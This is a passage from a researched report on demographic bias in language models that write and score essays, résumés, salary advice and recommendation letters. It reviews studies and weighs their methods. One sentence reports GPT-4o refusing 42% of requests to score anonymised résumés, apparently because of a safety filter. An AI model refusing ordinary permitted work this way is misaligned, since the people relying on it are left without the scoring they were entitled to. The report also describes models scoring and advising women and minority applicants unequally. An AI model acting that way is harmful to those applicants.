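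Confidently written papers consistently got better reviews than hesitant ones. Whether the style was native or non-native made much less difference, and the effect varied by model. This is encouraging for second-language authors, but the non-native style in the test was mild, with no grammatical errors and mainly a narrower vocabulary and plainer sentences. In one of the researchers' examples, the native version has "no straightforward matter" where the non-native version has "difficult", which some readers would prefer.

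The result for confidence has a weakness, because a careful reviewer might reasonably consider how sure an author seems of the findings. The hesitant versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions, such as "appears", per 1,000 words, about nine times as many as the originals (1.5), while the confident versions contained 0.8. Software that compared the meaning of each rewritten paper with the original gave the hesitant versions the lowest score for factual consistency (0.895, against 0.965 for the confident ones). Removing the hedges raised the score to 0.935, so they explain part of the difference. If the penalty for hesitation is real, it could still affect some groups more than others, because native and non-native speakers tend to express certainty differently.

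People would be better than software at checking whether two versions mean the same thing. To test a tool that marks school essays, a researcher could ask writers fluent in African American English and standard English to rewrite each essay in both. Both versions need to be rewrites, because paraphrasing alone can change a model's score. Other fluent speakers, who don't know what the study is for, would then read each pair and discard any in which one version makes a point the other leaves out. The model would mark the remaining versions separately, several times each, and the average score difference within pairs would be the effect of the dialect.

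Whether that effect is bias depends on what the mark is supposed to measure. An examiner can fairly deduct marks for nonstandard English in a test of standard English, but not in a science test. The deduction would be unfair there because the pupil has given the same answer as one who wrote in standard English.

### When is a gap in scores bias?

Researchers often have only essays written by real pupils, and groups can differ in how well they write, so a lower average score for one group is not enough to show bias. A better test is whether the model's scores differ from those of trained human markers more for one group than for another.

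Suppose that markers give native speakers an average of 4.2 out of 6 and second-language writers 3.6. A model that gives them 4.0 and 3.4 is slightly strict with everyone. If it gives them 4.0 and 3.1, then

extra penalty = (3.6 − 3.1) − (4.2 − 4.0) = 0.3 points

Averages can still mislead when a model gives nearly everyone the same score, as Alharbi's reviewers did. Compared with the markers, the model will seem more generous to the weaker group. The solution is to compare essays that the markers gave the same score, such as a 4.

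Two essays with the same mark can differ in quality, because a marker's score is partly luck. If one group of writers has a lower average, its high-scoring essays are more likely to have been lucky than another group's essays with the same marks. A perfectly accurate model would therefore score them slightly lower without any bias. Averaging several markers' scores for each essay reduces this problem, though the markers may share a bias. Research on human reviewers has a similar problem. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) found that, among borderline papers with the same scores, ICLR accepted those without an author from a top-25 institution 0.5 to 1.6 points less often, but noted that the people making the decisions might have seen differences in quality that the scores didn't reflect.

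The few studies that compare models with human markers by the writer's first language don't show a consistent penalty. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu, in which a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 scored 880 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The model gave higher scores than human markers did to Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers, and the gap was largest for German speakers. The sample included no native English speakers, so the study can't show whether the model treats second-language writers differently from native speakers.

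*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) included native speakers. First language affected the model's scoring errors more than gender did. When the model correctly guessed a writer's first-language background from the essay, its scores were further from the markers' for non-native writers than for native ones. When it guessed wrong, the pattern reversed. Essays that are easy to recognise as non-native may also be harder to score, so these results don't show that recognition causes the errors. The error measure also doesn't distinguish scores that were too high from scores that were too low, so some errors may have favoured the writers. Comparisons of model and marker scores by writers' race seem to be even rarer.

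Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?*, ran a much larger comparison, using ChatGPT's scores for 89,744 scientific papers from the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's national assessment of university research. ChatGPT saw only titles and abstracts, not authors' names. Compared with the official assessment, it still ranked papers with a male first author more favourably in 23 of 34 fields. The difference was significant in 13 fields, and favoured men in 11 of those.

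The names can't have caused this, and the complexity of the abstracts doesn't seem to explain it, but topics and methods might. Earlier studies found that ChatGPT gives higher scores to theory and experiments than to surveys, and women use some methods more than men do. A preference for certain methods would apply equally to every author, so it would be closer to adverse impact than to disparate treatment. Kousha and Thelwall also lacked expert scores for individual papers, because the organisers destroy them, so they used department averages instead. They suspect that doing this reversed the gender gap in a related comparison of citations, so their main result needs confirmation too.

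### AI-text detectors

AI-text detectors were once the best-known example of bias against second-language writers. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on TOEFL essays and on essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which reprints the results, reports that the detectors misclassified more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on the American ones. The essays that all seven got wrong had more predictable wording than the rest, and predictable wording is also typical of language models.

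Liang and colleagues then had ChatGPT rewrite the essays. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after it made their vocabulary more like a native speaker's, and more of the American essays after it simplified them. Students whose own writing would be falsely flagged could therefore avoid this by having ChatGPT revise it.

Those results describe the detectors of early 2023, and later work has narrowed their scope. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a reply from Turnitin, which found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than the 300-word minimum it recommends for its detector. Turnitin sells that detector to schools and universities, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but short texts do give any detector less evidence.

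The explanation also doesn't hold in every language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers, the opposite of the English result. A detector based only on predictable wording would be more likely to flag the native speakers' essays. The question is still open in English, and *Style as a Confound* (2026) examines it by comparing non-native authors' academic writing before and after language editing, so the author and content stay the same.

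## What happens when a biased draft or score reaches the next reader?

A biased draft can lower a person's chances even when the next reader treats everyone alike, because that reader judges the text as written. A biased score often goes to someone who could overrule it, but people tend to accept a model's recommendations. The few studies that follow a document from one step to the next find small gaps on average and larger ones in some occupations. Nearly all are experiments rather than studies of real hiring.

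### The writing effect and the scoring effect

*Automating inequality?*, published in *PNAS* on 16 November 2026, tested both how models write résumés and how they score candidates. According to Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, a report on the Russian news site SecurityLab, the researchers had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the US labour market, or 360 for each occupation. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, xAI's Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek version 3.2. The prompts randomly varied the job seeker's gender and kept everything else the same. The researchers then asked models to score the candidates and suggest a salary. Their preregistered plan, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, included a third version of the prompt that left gender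 out.

A woman can lose points in this process in two ways. The model may write her a weaker résumé, which is a writing effect, or it may give the same résumé a lower score because she is a woman, which is a scoring effect. To separate the two, a researcher has to score each résumé twice, once labeled as a woman's and once as a man's. The table illustrates this with invented scores out of 100.

| | Labelled as a man | Labelled as a woman |
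|---|---|---|
| Text written for a man | 82.0 | 80.8 |
| Text written for a woman | 81.0 | 79.8 |

Changing only the label from a man's to a woman's lowers the score by 1.2 points, and changing only the text lowers it by 1.0. A real woman would normally have both the woman's label and text, so she would score 79.8 against a man's 82.0, a gap of 2.2 points, or 2.7%. A screening audit that swaps names on fixed résumés would detect only the 1.2-point gap from the label.

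In the *PNAS* study, models scored the same document differently when the researchers changed the stated gender, and the wording that the models had chosen for men and women also affected the scores. Women's résumés more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion.

After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier could still tell 81% of the time whether a model had written a résumé for a man or a woman. Leininger and colleagues found similar leakage in German résumés, but part of it seemed to come from harmless words for "specialist". The differences in the *PNAS* study fit a stereotype more closely than those in the German résumés. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out that the 81% applies to the experimental texts and doesn't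 show how well an employer could guess a real applicant's gender. Even so, an employer who deletes the name before scoring removes only the bias in scoring, because the bias in writing is already in the text.

The résumés for men and women became more alike when the prompt included the candidate's education and experience. This evidence that concrete facts reduce bias in drafting is better than what the older studies offer, and it comes mostly from recent models. But the bias in scoring remained, both with these details and when the researchers asked for gender neutrality.

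### An average near zero

In occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, they scored about 2.7% lower than men. Where women hold more than 80%, they scored higher than men by about the same amount. The average gap across all 98 occupations was close to zero.

Carlos Carrasco Farré teaches AI at Toulouse Business School and did not work on the study. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), he says the models mirror the labour market, which penalises women or men wherever they are the minority. A system could therefore seem fair on average without being fair in any occupation. He also thinks this explains why earlier studies contradicted each other.

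Occupation probably explains only some of the contradictions. Cruz and colleagues found a similar pattern in Mexico, with the largest advantage for women in teaching and nursing. But models in Rozado's paired test chose women more often than men in all 70 professions, including those that few women enter, and An and colleagues found the same pattern of scores in male-dominated and female-dominated occupations. These audits may differ partly because they used fixed résumés. If models write weaker résumés for women in male-dominated jobs, an audit that gives both sexes the same résumé will overstate women's prospects in those jobs.

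The researchers also simulated a first round of screening. In occupations where women hold less than 10% of jobs, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass. A score gap of 2.7% can have this effect because many applicants for the same job get similar scores, so a small shift moves a fair number of them across the cut-off. If half of all applicants pass, 4.8 points corresponds to a shift of only about 0.12 standard deviations.

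A 4.8-point gap between men's and women's pass rates is more serious when fewer people pass. If 50% of men pass, 45.2% of women do, and the selection-rate ratio is 0.90. If 20% of men pass, 15.2% of women do, and the ratio is 0.76. The ratio falls below the four-fifths threshold whenever fewer than 24% of men pass. Pass rates that low are common for popular jobs.

### Advice about pay

When the prompt stated the candidate's gender, the models suggested salaries that were on average 1.6% lower for women than for comparable men, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. The difference could reach about $186 in occupations where men and women already earn very different amounts. Carrasco Farré notes that the average difference is far smaller than the actual pay gap.

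The researchers repeated the pay test using men's and women's names instead of stating gender. In occupations with a large pay gap, five of the six models still suggested less pay for women, while GPT-5.4 suggested more. Gerszberg and colleagues had earlier also found that most models offer women less money, with GPT-4 as an exception.

An applicant may take a model's salary suggestion as an objective valuation of her work and ask for less at the interview. The employer would then make a lower offer without using a model. An audit of the employer's software couldn't detect this bias, because it enters through the applicant's request.

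Models may also affect who applies. Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, argue that this could matter more than anything in screening. In their experiment, participants decided whether to apply for a competitive job when a person, a model or both together would judge the application. The screening gaps in the *PNAS* study would not include anyone who was put off applying.

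### Invented careers

A draft can also contain different facts for men and women. In a study that *Nature* published in October 2025, Douglas Guilbeault, Solène Delecourt and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan asked ChatGPT for more than 34,500 résumés for 54 occupations, using typical male and female names. Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* reports that ChatGPT gave women work histories that made them younger and less experienced than men. When the researchers then asked it to rate the résumés, it gave older men the highest ratings.

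The lower ratings for women could have arisen without bias in the scoring. If ChatGPT had already written fewer years of work into the women's résumés, an even-handed reader who values experience would have rated them lower. The *PNAS* study is more informative about scoring bias because it compared scores for the same text under both genders.

Few applicants would let a model invent their age or employment history, so the *Nature* study exaggerates the risk to someone who supplies her own dates. It is more relevant to people who give a model very little information, and to software that fills in gaps. The study also suggests that the age gap in ChatGPT's résumés comes from how women and men are shown online. The researchers analysed more than 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, and found that these show women as younger than men, especially in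 well-paid and high-status occupations. ChatGPT's résumés also made women younger than men, although census data show no such age gap among workers.

### Models that prefer model-written text

A screening model may respond to how an applicant produced a résumé as well as to what it contains. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that AI evaluators prefer applications from some models regardless of the candidate's quality. This becomes a demographic problem if some groups use these tools less than others, although a man and a woman who use the same tool would get the same advantage.

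Women use generative AI less than men, according to *When AI Met Gender*, a report by Seo and Chung for King's College London. Their explanations include women's lower confidence in their own skills and greater awareness of the risks. If screeners favor model-written résumés, this difference in use probably has a modest effect on hiring. Suppose a screener advances 30% of model-written résumés and 20% of equally good human-written ones, and that 60% of men and 50% of women use a model. Then 26% of men advance (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 20%) and 25% of women. The one-point gap is the 10-point difference in use multiplied by the 10-point difference in success.

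In this example, people who write their own applications are a third less likely to advance than equally good applicants who use a model, a far larger disadvantage than women face as a group. People whose natural style already gets lower scores from models, such as writers of African American English, probably have the most to gain from a rewrite. The choice of tool also matters, because evaluators favour text from only certain models and an applicant can't know which model the employer uses.

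A woman applying for a job that mostly men do faces a risk whether or not she uses a model to write her résumé. If she writes it herself, a screener may prefer a man's model-written one. But a model may describe her as friendly and helpful when the job calls for other qualities. She can reduce this second risk by giving the model specific facts and checking which ones it keeps.

### Reviewers who follow the recommendation

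Human reviewers, whom employers often describe as the safeguard against a biased score, may follow it instead. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés with the help of simulated language models whose recommendations favoured candidates of particular races. Participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was only moderate, according to a summary of the results in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026).

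The 90% is a maximum, and some of the agreement would have happened anyway. A reviewer who saw no recommendation and picked either of two equally good candidates half the time would agree with the model in 50% of cases by chance. Agreement of 90% would therefore mean that the model had changed about 40 decisions in every 100, which is still a large effect.

Nobody was really hiring in this experiment. A manager who has to work with the new employee might read the résumés more carefully, but a recruiter with 300 applications and one afternoon might read them less carefully. The recruiter might also have good reason to trust the model. In Castleman and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better of two unequal résumés about nine times out of ten, and someone who had seen it do that would reasonably go along with it in a close case, where a name is most likely to affect the outcome.

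A reviewer can't normally see the bias in a single recommendation, because each rejected applicant has some weakness that could justify the decision. The pattern appears only over hundreds of cases. Human review can make a biased score less harmful but still leave the outcome unfair. A reviewer who follows a screener 90% of the time, and decides the rest without bias, would only reduce a 4.8-point gap to 4.3 points. If the reviewer followed the screener 50% of the time, the gap would be 2.4 points.

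### Readers of a biased draft

A biased draft is harder to correct than a biased score. A recruiter who doubts a score can check it against the résumé, but if the résumé itself is weaker than it should be, there is usually no better version to compare it with. Similarly, even a careful, unprejudiced manager who read only the vague summary of a woman's health in Rickman's study could not have recovered the diagnoses named in the man's version.

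Evidence from human-written letters suggests that wording has lasting effects. Bocconi University's *When Your Career Is Decided by Adjectives* describes a study by Alessandra Casarico, Audinga Baltrunaitė and Lucia Rizzica of 25,000 letters written for economists over ten years. Candidates described as outstanding were more likely to get a post at a top university, while those whose letters stressed hard work were less likely to. Bocconi University also reports that candidates called brilliant later published more and advanced faster, and that the differences remained after controlling for scientific quality.

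This doesn't prove that the adjectives caused the success. A supervisor who calls a student brilliant may know something that the publication record doesn't show and that would also explain why the student goes on to publish more. Liu, Lee and Bai's experiment with Jennifer and John is stronger evidence of causation, because the researchers assigned the words at random and they still changed who was chosen as leader.

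### Writers who take up a model's bias

A person who drafts with a model's help might correct its stereotypes or repeat them. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 123 students, mostly in their final year, at a university in Bangladesh. Each student wrote one career plan, about a man or a woman, from the same biographies the researchers had given Llama 3.3. Some students worked without AI, and the others had to send the model at least three requests before writing the final text themselves.

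One group's model had instructions to rely on the person's experience and avoid stereotypes. The other group's model had hidden instructions to steer men towards typically male jobs and women towards typically female ones. The table shows the share of agentic sentences in the students' own plans.

| Help with writing | About men | About women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 63.2% | 11.7 points |
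| Model told to avoid stereotypes | 67.6% | 64.4% | 3.2 points |
| Model told to follow stereotypes | 72.3% | 48.1% | 24.2 points |

The biased model changed what students wrote about women but had little effect on what they wrote about men. Students with the biased model also recommended a mostly female occupation in 70% of their plans about women, compared with 15% for students with the neutral model. In plans about men, the share recommending a typically male occupation rose only from 62% with the neutral model to 74% with the biased one.

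The students didn't seem to notice this. None of the 83 who used a model reported anything unusual about its suggestions. Those with the biased model rated its influence on their recommendations at 3.50 out of 5, slightly below the 3.71 given by students with the neutral model.

The experiment shows that people pass on a strong bias if a tool has one. But the researchers had told the model to be biased, and those instructions produced a far larger gap in Llama's own plans than normal prompts do, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary writing assistants have this effect.

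The numbers are also less certain than they appear in the table. The gap with the biased model was clearly larger than the gap with the neutral one. It was also 12.5 points larger than the gap without AI, but the reported test results imply a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so this difference could be due to chance. The fall in agentic language about women, from 63.2% to 48.1%, is statistically significant when tested on its own. The neutral model's apparent improvement over students working alone could easily be due to chance.

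Two other studies that Hossain and colleagues discuss point to the same conclusion. Wambsganss and colleagues (2023) gave German-speaking students an AI assistant for peer reviews and found no significant gender bias in either its suggestions or the students' texts, so the assistant apparently had no bias to pass on. Baumler and Daumé (2026) had people write stories with predictive text. The stories remained stereotyped even when the suggestions went against the stereotype, so a fair tool doesn't necessarily remove writers' own assumptions.

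### Judging people for using AI

Readers may also react to knowing that someone used AI. Zehra Chatoo, founder of the think tank Code For Good Now, had AI generate identical résumés for a man and a woman and showed them to 1,000 British adults. Pringle's *AI generated identical résumés for a man and a woman* (2026) reports that the man's résumé had a 97% approval rating and that readers were more likely to call the woman's weak. Allwork.Space's *Identical AI-Generated Resumes Reveal Stark Bias Against Women Who Use AI* (2026) interprets the result as a double standard about using AI at work.

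The survey is too weak to support this. It used one name for each gender, James and Emily, and Kaplan and colleagues' letters for James and Mary show how misleading a single pair can be. The respondents were members of the public, not recruiters. Since the résumés differed in only one way, the survey can't separate a penalty for using AI from a general preference for James. To do that, the researchers would need a second pair that readers believed the applicants had written themselves. The headline figures may also measure different things, because Emily's 76% is the share who rated her résumé strong, while James's 97% is described as approval.

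Seo and Chung report that women who use AI are seen as less competent, which gives the idea some support. If it is right, a model-written résumé could help a woman when software reads it but hurt her when a person does.

### How small gaps add up

A gap that looks tolerable at each stage of a hiring process can become serious over several stages. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs in an occupation where few women work. Half the men pass each of three stages, and women pass each stage at a rate 4.8 percentage points lower, the figure from the *PNAS* simulation. About 125 men and 92 women would pass all three stages.

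| After | Men left | Women left | Gap | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 500 | 452 | 4.8 points | 0.90 |
| Second stage | 250 | 204 | 4.6 points | 0.82 |
| Third stage | 125 | 92 | 3.3 points | 0.74 |

The whole process fails the four-fifths rule, even though each stage would pass on its own. The percentage-point gap between men and women shrinks from stage to stage because fewer people of either sex remain. An employer who looked only at that gap would think the process was becoming fairer.

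The example assumes that the same bias recurs at every stage. This is plausible if the same résumé, score or summary goes to each reader, or if each stage uses the same model. If only the first stage is biased, 113 women remain at the end and the ratio stays at 0.90. The ratio might rise slightly, because a biased first stage holds women to a higher standard. The women who pass are then slightly stronger on average than the men who pass, and a fair second stage would advance a larger share of them.

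The same arithmetic applies to men in occupations where most workers are women, since the *PNAS* study found a penalty of similar size for them. Someone applying to many employers with a 45.2% chance of passing the first stage, instead of 50%, needs about 11% more applications to pass it as often.

Pay differences can accumulate over a career. If a woman accepts a starting salary 1.6% below a man's and both then get the same percentage rises, she stays 1.6% behind. But if she changes jobs and asks a model what to request each time, and it starts from her current salary and again suggests 1.6% less than it would to a man, then after five such salaries

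total shortfall = 1 − 0.984⁵ ≈ 7.7%

This is close to a worst case because it assumes she follows the advice exactly and every employer agrees to it. An employer with a fixed salary for the post would remove the difference at the first job change.

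## Where do the differences come from, and can they be removed?

Many models favor women when choosing whom to interview but suggest lower pay for them, so a single cause probably can't explain every gap. Researchers have proposed three causes, each with some support: associations that models learn from human text, post-training that suppresses or reverses those associations, and missing details in a prompt, which a model fills in by assuming a typical person. Simply asking a model to be fair does little. People who can only use a model can reduce the gaps most by deleting the name, while people who can alter the model can reduce them most by editing its internal calculations.

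### Associations learned from human text

A language model learns to predict text that people wrote, so it also learns who usually appears in which job. If sentences about nurses mostly continue with "she", a model has to connect nursing with women to predict those sentences well.

The main evidence that the differences come from training text is that models' choices resemble the labour market. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found that models recommended women less often for male-dominated jobs, and Cruz and colleagues found the largest advantage for women in teaching and nursing. Models' advice about pay also resembles the labour market. For *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), researchers asked four models for salary targets 80,000 times, using men's and women's names. All four recommended more for men, by $5,820 on average. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B to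 $15,915 for a Claude model, so post-training has clearly not reversed the bias in every task. The resemblance doesn't prove that training text causes the differences. A direct test would train the same model with and without that text, and none of these studies did that.

Models can also form stereotypes that were not in their training data. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a hiring game that researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago gave to language models. The candidates came from four invented ethnic groups, including the Tufa, and were all equally likely to succeed in any job. When people played the game earlier, those who saw a Tufa doctor fail rarely hired another Tufa doctor, so they had little chance to discover that the failure was bad luck. The models also came to sort the groups into different occupations,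 and did so more than people, according to Sky TG24's *Quando l'AI discrimina nei colloqui di lavoro* (2026). This is a risk for tools that receive feedback on their earlier choices, but a screener that reads each application in a fresh prompt has no such feedback to learn from.

### Post-training

Several researchers suspect that post-training meant to remove prejudice has overcorrected for it. The best way to check is to compare a model before and after post-training, which outsiders can do only if the developer publishes both versions.

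*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) made this comparison with ten pairs of open models from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families. Each model chose between two candidates 70,800 times, across 177 US occupations. The résumés stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status, and the researchers separated the effects of these traits from those of education, experience and skills. The table shows how often, by their estimates, a model would pick the first candidate over an equally qualified second one.

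| Candidates | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Woman against man | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Black against white | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| Disabled against non-disabled | 49.1% | 47.8% |

The researchers describe the same changes as increases of 396% in the advantage for women, 413% in the advantage for Black candidates and 152% in the penalty for disability. The percentages are large mainly because the initial effects were tiny.

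Before post-training, these models already slightly favored women and Black candidates, and they barely distinguished strong candidates from weak ones. Post-training strengthened these preferences, but it also increased the weight of every qualification by 235% to 352%, so the models began to respond to everything in the résumé. Relative to qualifications, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew by only about 10% to 50%, and the disability penalty shrank. Much of the change may therefore come from models learning to use résumés rather than learning about fairness.

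The training data offers some support for the fairness explanation. Olmo 3 is the only family in the study with fully public training data. In its safety post-training data, examples arguing for a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. That could explain why disabled candidates gained nothing. But three groups are too few to establish a pattern, and the match is imperfect, since race had slightly more of these examples than gender, but Black candidates had a smaller advantage than women.

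The idea that post-training reversed the hiring gap is still a hypothesis. The results for open models make it plausible that post-training enlarges demographic preferences, but nobody outside the companies can run the same comparison on the main GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

### Filling gaps with a typical person

When a prompt contains few details about a person, the model has to fill in the rest, and the most likely details are those of a typical member of the person's group. This would explain why, in the *PNAS* study of November 2026, concrete facts made the résumés for men and women more alike.

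Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in screening. Some candidates had no work experience, and their résumés also showed no skills because skills were described only under past jobs. Among these candidates, post-training cut the odds of selection by a further 5% to 7% for those who were women, Black or disabled. Economists call this statistical discrimination, in which an evaluator who lacks information about an individual relies on beliefs about the group. The same model can therefore favour women with full résumés but penalise women more than men when experience and skills are missing.

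### Associations that don't reach the output

A model may encode an association without acting on it in a test. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for such associations in three small open-weight models. A model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at each layer of processing. The researchers averaged the activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", then subtracted the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". The difference is a direction from novice to expert. The further a new prompt's activations lie along it, the higher the model's internal estimate of the person's competence.

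Fuentes and Mueller checked that this estimate could affect behaviour. Pushing the activations towards "expert" raised the share of applicants that Gemma 2 2B would hire from 50% to 75%, and pushing them towards "novice" lowered it to 25%.

They then asked the models questions from 20 occupations and added a statement about the user's gender, race, income or other background. The internal estimates varied more between groups than the reading level of the answers did. Only income produced clear differences in both. In a separate hiring task, the internal estimates again differed between groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. The researchers conclude that tests of behaviour understate the bias that models encode.

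This evidence is only suggestive. Reading level is a crude measure of how a model treats someone, and according to the caption of the study's main chart, there were no significant differences by gender or race. The internal estimates also don't follow one familiar stereotype, since Gemma 2 9B's estimates were high for low-income, Hispanic and Black users. Stating the user's occupation narrowed the differences in two models but often widened them in Gemma 2 9B.

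An association does no harm if it never changes the output, but one that has no effect with one prompt might affect the output with another. Similarly, in Karvonen and Marks' audit, adding a description of the employer exposed gaps that had not appeared with a plain prompt.

### Instructions to be fair

The simplest remedy is a sentence in the prompt telling the model to ignore gender and race. In the *PNAS* study, asking the models to be neutral had almost no effect, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%. That increase was at least seven times the original gap, which was only about 2.7% even in the most segregated occupations. Carrasco Farré told SMC España that, in his experience, many companies rely on instructions like these.

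Karvonen and Marks tried four instructions, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. All four worked in plain prompts. When the prompt described a real company, gaps returned. Their size depended on the wording and reached 15 points for some combinations of model, company and instruction. An employer's instruction that worked in a trial may therefore stop working after someone edits the rest of the prompt.

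Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested a more specific instruction in Japan. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 convert 60 real American résumés, 30 each from finance and healthcare, to the standard Japanese format. Five models scored each résumé from 1 to 10 under twelve men's and twelve women's first names, all with the surname Sato. The jobs were finance manager, secretary, doctor and nurse. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The gap was clear in four models but too small to distinguish from chance in Llama 3.3 70B.

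The researchers then told the models, in Japanese, to disregard the name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The gap fell only to 0.14 points. The true effect could be anything from a reduction of about 0.07 points to a slight increase, so the instruction may have helped a little but did not close the gap. The researchers tested only one wording, and another might work better.

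### Facts and explanations

Giving the model facts about the person works better than asking it to be neutral, though in the *PNAS* study the facts helped with drafting but not with scoring. In Adamczyk and colleagues' test of educational advice, facts reduced the effect of a pupil's background but did not eliminate it. Collecting the facts takes time, and whoever chooses them can introduce their own bias.

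Employers might also ask a model to explain its decision, hoping this will make it focus on qualifications. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested this with 18 models, asking for two or three sentences of explanation before each verdict. When the models compared résumés in pairs, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated demographic groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points. When they scored résumés separately, it rose from 6.3 to 7.2 points. Neither increase was consistent across models, and the gap shrank in some. Explanations can also be falsely reassuring. In Karvonen and Marks' audit, the models' written reasons never mentioned race or gender, even when these had changed the decision.

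### Removing the name

If a name causes the bias, deleting it should help, as it did in Rozado's paired test. Hoffstedde and colleagues used a program that replaced every name with a placeholder before the model read the résumé, and the advantage for women almost disappeared.

This result was close to inevitable because, without names, the man's and woman's versions of each résumé were identical, so any remaining difference could only be noise. The experiment shows that the name signaled gender in these résumés, but not that deleting it would remove the difference for a real résumé with other clues to gender.

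When the researchers replaced names with a placeholder, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests, apparently because of its safety filter, and they had to leave it out of this part of the analysis. Employers who add a language model to a screening system should check for refusals, because otherwise some applicants may never receive a score.

### Languages and hobbies

The Singapore study by Tan and colleagues, published in March 2026, tested résumés without names but with other demographic clues. The researchers collected 100 real job descriptions from 20 occupations, leaving out any that required a particular language or ethnicity. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one résumé for each job, each with a small weakness, such as slightly too little experience, so that scores could go up as well as down.

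They then added a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. A Malay résumé might list Malay and volunteering at a mosque, and an Indian one Tamil and volunteering at a temple. Hobbies included building custom PCs on the men's résumés and baking pastries on the women's. With five versions for each of the eight groups, plus the original without the added section, there were 41 résumés per job and 4,100 in all.

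The models identified both gender and ethnicity almost perfectly. The next table shows Gemini 3 Flash's F1 scores as the researchers restored one kind of information at a time. An F1 score of 1 means every guess was right.

| Information in the résumé | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | About 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | About 0.98 | 0.77 |
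| Languages, activities and volunteering | About 0.98 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The languages listed on a résumé were enough to identify ethnicity, while identifying gender required combining several weaker clues. Thirty-two volunteers who saw the full résumés could also identify both, scoring 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender.

The clues also affected the outcomes. In one test, each model compared a résumé with the original, which lacked the extra section. It saw the pair in both orders and could declare a tie. In the other test, each model scored all 41 résumés separately from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the top score for the job. Résumés suggesting Chinese men did best in both tests. Those suggesting Indian candidates did worst in the direct comparisons, and those suggesting Malay women did worst in the scoring. Men ranked above women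 within all four ethnic groups in the scoring, unlike in most audits that vary names. In the direct comparisons, Indian and Malay women ranked above men of the same ethnicity.

Some of these differences may arise because the models prefer details that suggest useful job skills. A robotics club suggests technical skill, and Mandarin could help with customers in a country where about three-quarters of residents are Chinese, even if the advertisement doesn't mention it. Tan and colleagues reply that the ranking of the groups was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. When they varied only the languages, the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models tested, but the models may have preferred it because Mandarin could be useful at work.

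The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical clues and put several in each résumé, so the gaps are probably larger than those between ordinary applicants. They describe their results as a stress test, not an estimate of discrimination in real hiring. Still, a model may be able to infer applicants' demographic groups even if an employer deletes their names. Deleting the whole section would remove most of these clues, but would also hide languages that some jobs need and volunteering that may be a young applicant's best evidence of experience.

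### Gender cues in recommendation letters

Letters are harder to anonymise, because the clues may be spread through every paragraph. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) studied 8,992 letters for applicants to a US training programme in anaesthesiology. They replaced names with placeholders and changed every male word to its female equivalent, such as "he" to "she" and "father" to "mother". They then trained three language models to guess each applicant's gender from the edited text.

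The best model predicted the applicant's gender correctly 68% of the time. Guessing "man" every time would have done slightly better, because men made up 69% of the applicants. On a measure that gives equal weight to both genders, the researchers report that the models still beat chance. Words such as "emotional" and "humanitarian" tended to indicate a woman.

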